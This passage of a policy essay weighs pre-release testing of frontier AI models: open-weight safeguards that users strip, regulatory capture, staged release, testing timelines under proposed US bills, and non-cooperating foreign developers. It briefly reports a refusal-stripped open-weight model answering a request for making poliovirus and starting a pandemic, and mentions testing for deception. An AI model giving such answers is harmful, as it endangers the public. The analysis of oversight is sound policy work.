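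Testers should measure what an open-weight model can do without its safeguards, because that result stays relevant after users remove them. Some people consider testing these models pointless because users will strip out whatever safeguards the testers approved. A commentary in Tech Policy Press replies that closed models can lose their safeguards too, for instance through fine-tuning, but this is a weak reply because the developer of a closed model can refuse to run the fine-tuning. The same commentary describes an open-weight Chinese model, already stripped of its refusals, that answered a researcher who asked how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The danger depends on whether that answer would have worked, which only a proper test can determine.

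### Whom the rules would protect

David Sacks and other critics make a plausible charge of regulatory capture. The fixed costs of testing are small for a company with a $10 billion budget, and every open-weight model that fails a test leaves more customers for closed models.

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act answer that its duties grow with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. A startup that trains small models would have no duties, and only a handful of companies would need a licensed evaluator. If a yearly audit cost $2 million (an invented figure), three audits would take 0.6% of the AI budget of a developer at the $1 billion spending threshold. Delay could hurt more than fees, because a rival may overtake a developer that releases a model a month late.

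Anthropic's record on state laws is ambiguous evidence of its motives. Axios reported that in Massachusetts it endorsed a bill that would have required independent tests every six months and let the attorney general sue developers, while OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. A company that asks for expensive duties for itself may be sincere, but it may also know that it can afford them more easily than its rivals can.

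The October draft could lead to a different kind of capture, where the rules are too weak. Evaluators would certify themselves, with no licence or official standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicts they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act deals with this partly by letting the government revoke an evaluator's licence if a model it verified turns out not to be safe enough. But the developer would still choose its evaluator. The government could assign evaluators instead, which would cost nothing extra and remove their incentive to please developers.

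Commercial interests have shaped the other side too. Nvidia, which sells chips to companies that run open-weight models, campaigned for those models shortly before the August programme apparently left them out. Nearly everyone who knows these models in detail also has money at stake, so a rule's design is better evidence of whom it protects than who supports it. A test with a published pass mark and an evaluator the developer did not choose would be hard to use against a competitor.

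### Releasing a model in stages

A model can be released in stages, so a government doesn't have to choose between allowing a release and forbidding it. Under the June 2 order, a model can go to the government first, then to trusted partners such as operators of critical infrastructure, and then to the public. Each step gives defenders a head start, and the developer of a closed model can reverse any step.

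An open-weight developer could similarly offer the model on its own servers for some months and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happened. This period would show what ordinary users do with the model and which safeguards they break. It would reveal much less about what someone could achieve by fine-tuning the weights, so a few vetted laboratories would have to test that separately. Hosting the model first would also delay the main benefits of open weights, such as privacy for a hospital's patient records.

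Stages let testers give a more precise answer than pass or fail. They might approve a model for hosted use but not for publication, or approve publishing a version trained without virology data. Moonshot made a similar choice on its own when it left security-related data out of part of K3.1 Pro's training.

It is hard to decide when the wait should end. If the developer may publish once closed models are well ahead, the standard loosens every few months. If it must wait until defences are ready, someone has to judge when they are, and defences in biology could take years.

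### Whether testing can keep up

Developers now release major versions about every three months. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 and Fable 5.1 by September 1, 84 days later. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro 100 days after those of K3. The 30 days in the June order would take up about a third of either interval. On the faster trend, METR's time horizon grows by about a fifth in 30 days, so a model held back a month for test results would still be close to the frontier when it came out.

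Whether 30 days is enough depends on what the testers are looking for. British and American testers had joint results on K3's hacking ability in the same month that Moonshot announced the model. Research into subtle behavioral problems such as deception takes longer, and the outside evaluators now working on them at OpenAI have assignments of six weeks to four months. Testers can therefore learn a good deal about hacking from a short test before release, but much less about misalignment. They could gain time by starting during training, as the SAFE AI Act would allow with its resident evaluators, but only if the developer lets them in.

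Tests also go out of date. The FRONTIER Act would make evaluators explain how their methods will keep pace with the technology, and would let the government revoke a licence when new technology makes those methods obsolete. This would help with the next model, but not with an open-weight model that passed the old test and is already on thousands of computers. Some of the necessary methods don't exist yet, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank. It found that the most important requirements in a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, depend on these missing methods.

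Tests done at release don't cover later changes to a model, so it has to be tested again when it changes. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has to issue a new report after a "substantial modification", which can include adding a feature, giving customers a new way to fine-tune the model or publishing its weights. That works when the developer makes the change. If a stranger fine-tunes a published model, the bill arguably makes the stranger a frontier developer, because it counts the computing used in the original training run as well as in the fine-tuning. This would reach many more people than Europe's one-third test does. An honest hobbyist with a harmless variant might have to file a report, but an anonymous user who removes a model's refusals won't file one. The only practical time to test modifications of an open-weight model is therefore before release, when testers can make the likely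 ones themselves.

The laws would also take a long time to start working. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would begin after 18 months. The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives the government 180 days to write rules for evaluators, and gives the largest developers up to a year after the first licence is issued to hire one. At METR's faster rate, models' time horizons would double five times in 18 months, so the first models to face mandatory tests would have time horizons about 32 times as long as those of the models on sale when Congress passed the law.

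### Developers who do not take part

Chinese developers do not have to let American officials test their models before release. If only American developers had to wait for test results, their closed models would come out later relative to Chinese models, and American companies would have another reason not to publish weights.

Amodei says that testing would need to be global to work, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to it. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because an epidemic would threaten China too. Tech Policy Press suggests making safety tests a condition of access to the American market for every model, foreign or domestic. Moonshot might accept, since it earns money from customers abroad. A laboratory that gives its models away and has no foreign business would have little to lose by refusing, though the United States could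 still forbid American hosting companies to carry its models.

Testing a foreign model has some value even without cooperation. Officials can't stop the release, but they can examine the model on the day it appears, warn companies whose software it can attack, and tell hospitals what to repair first.
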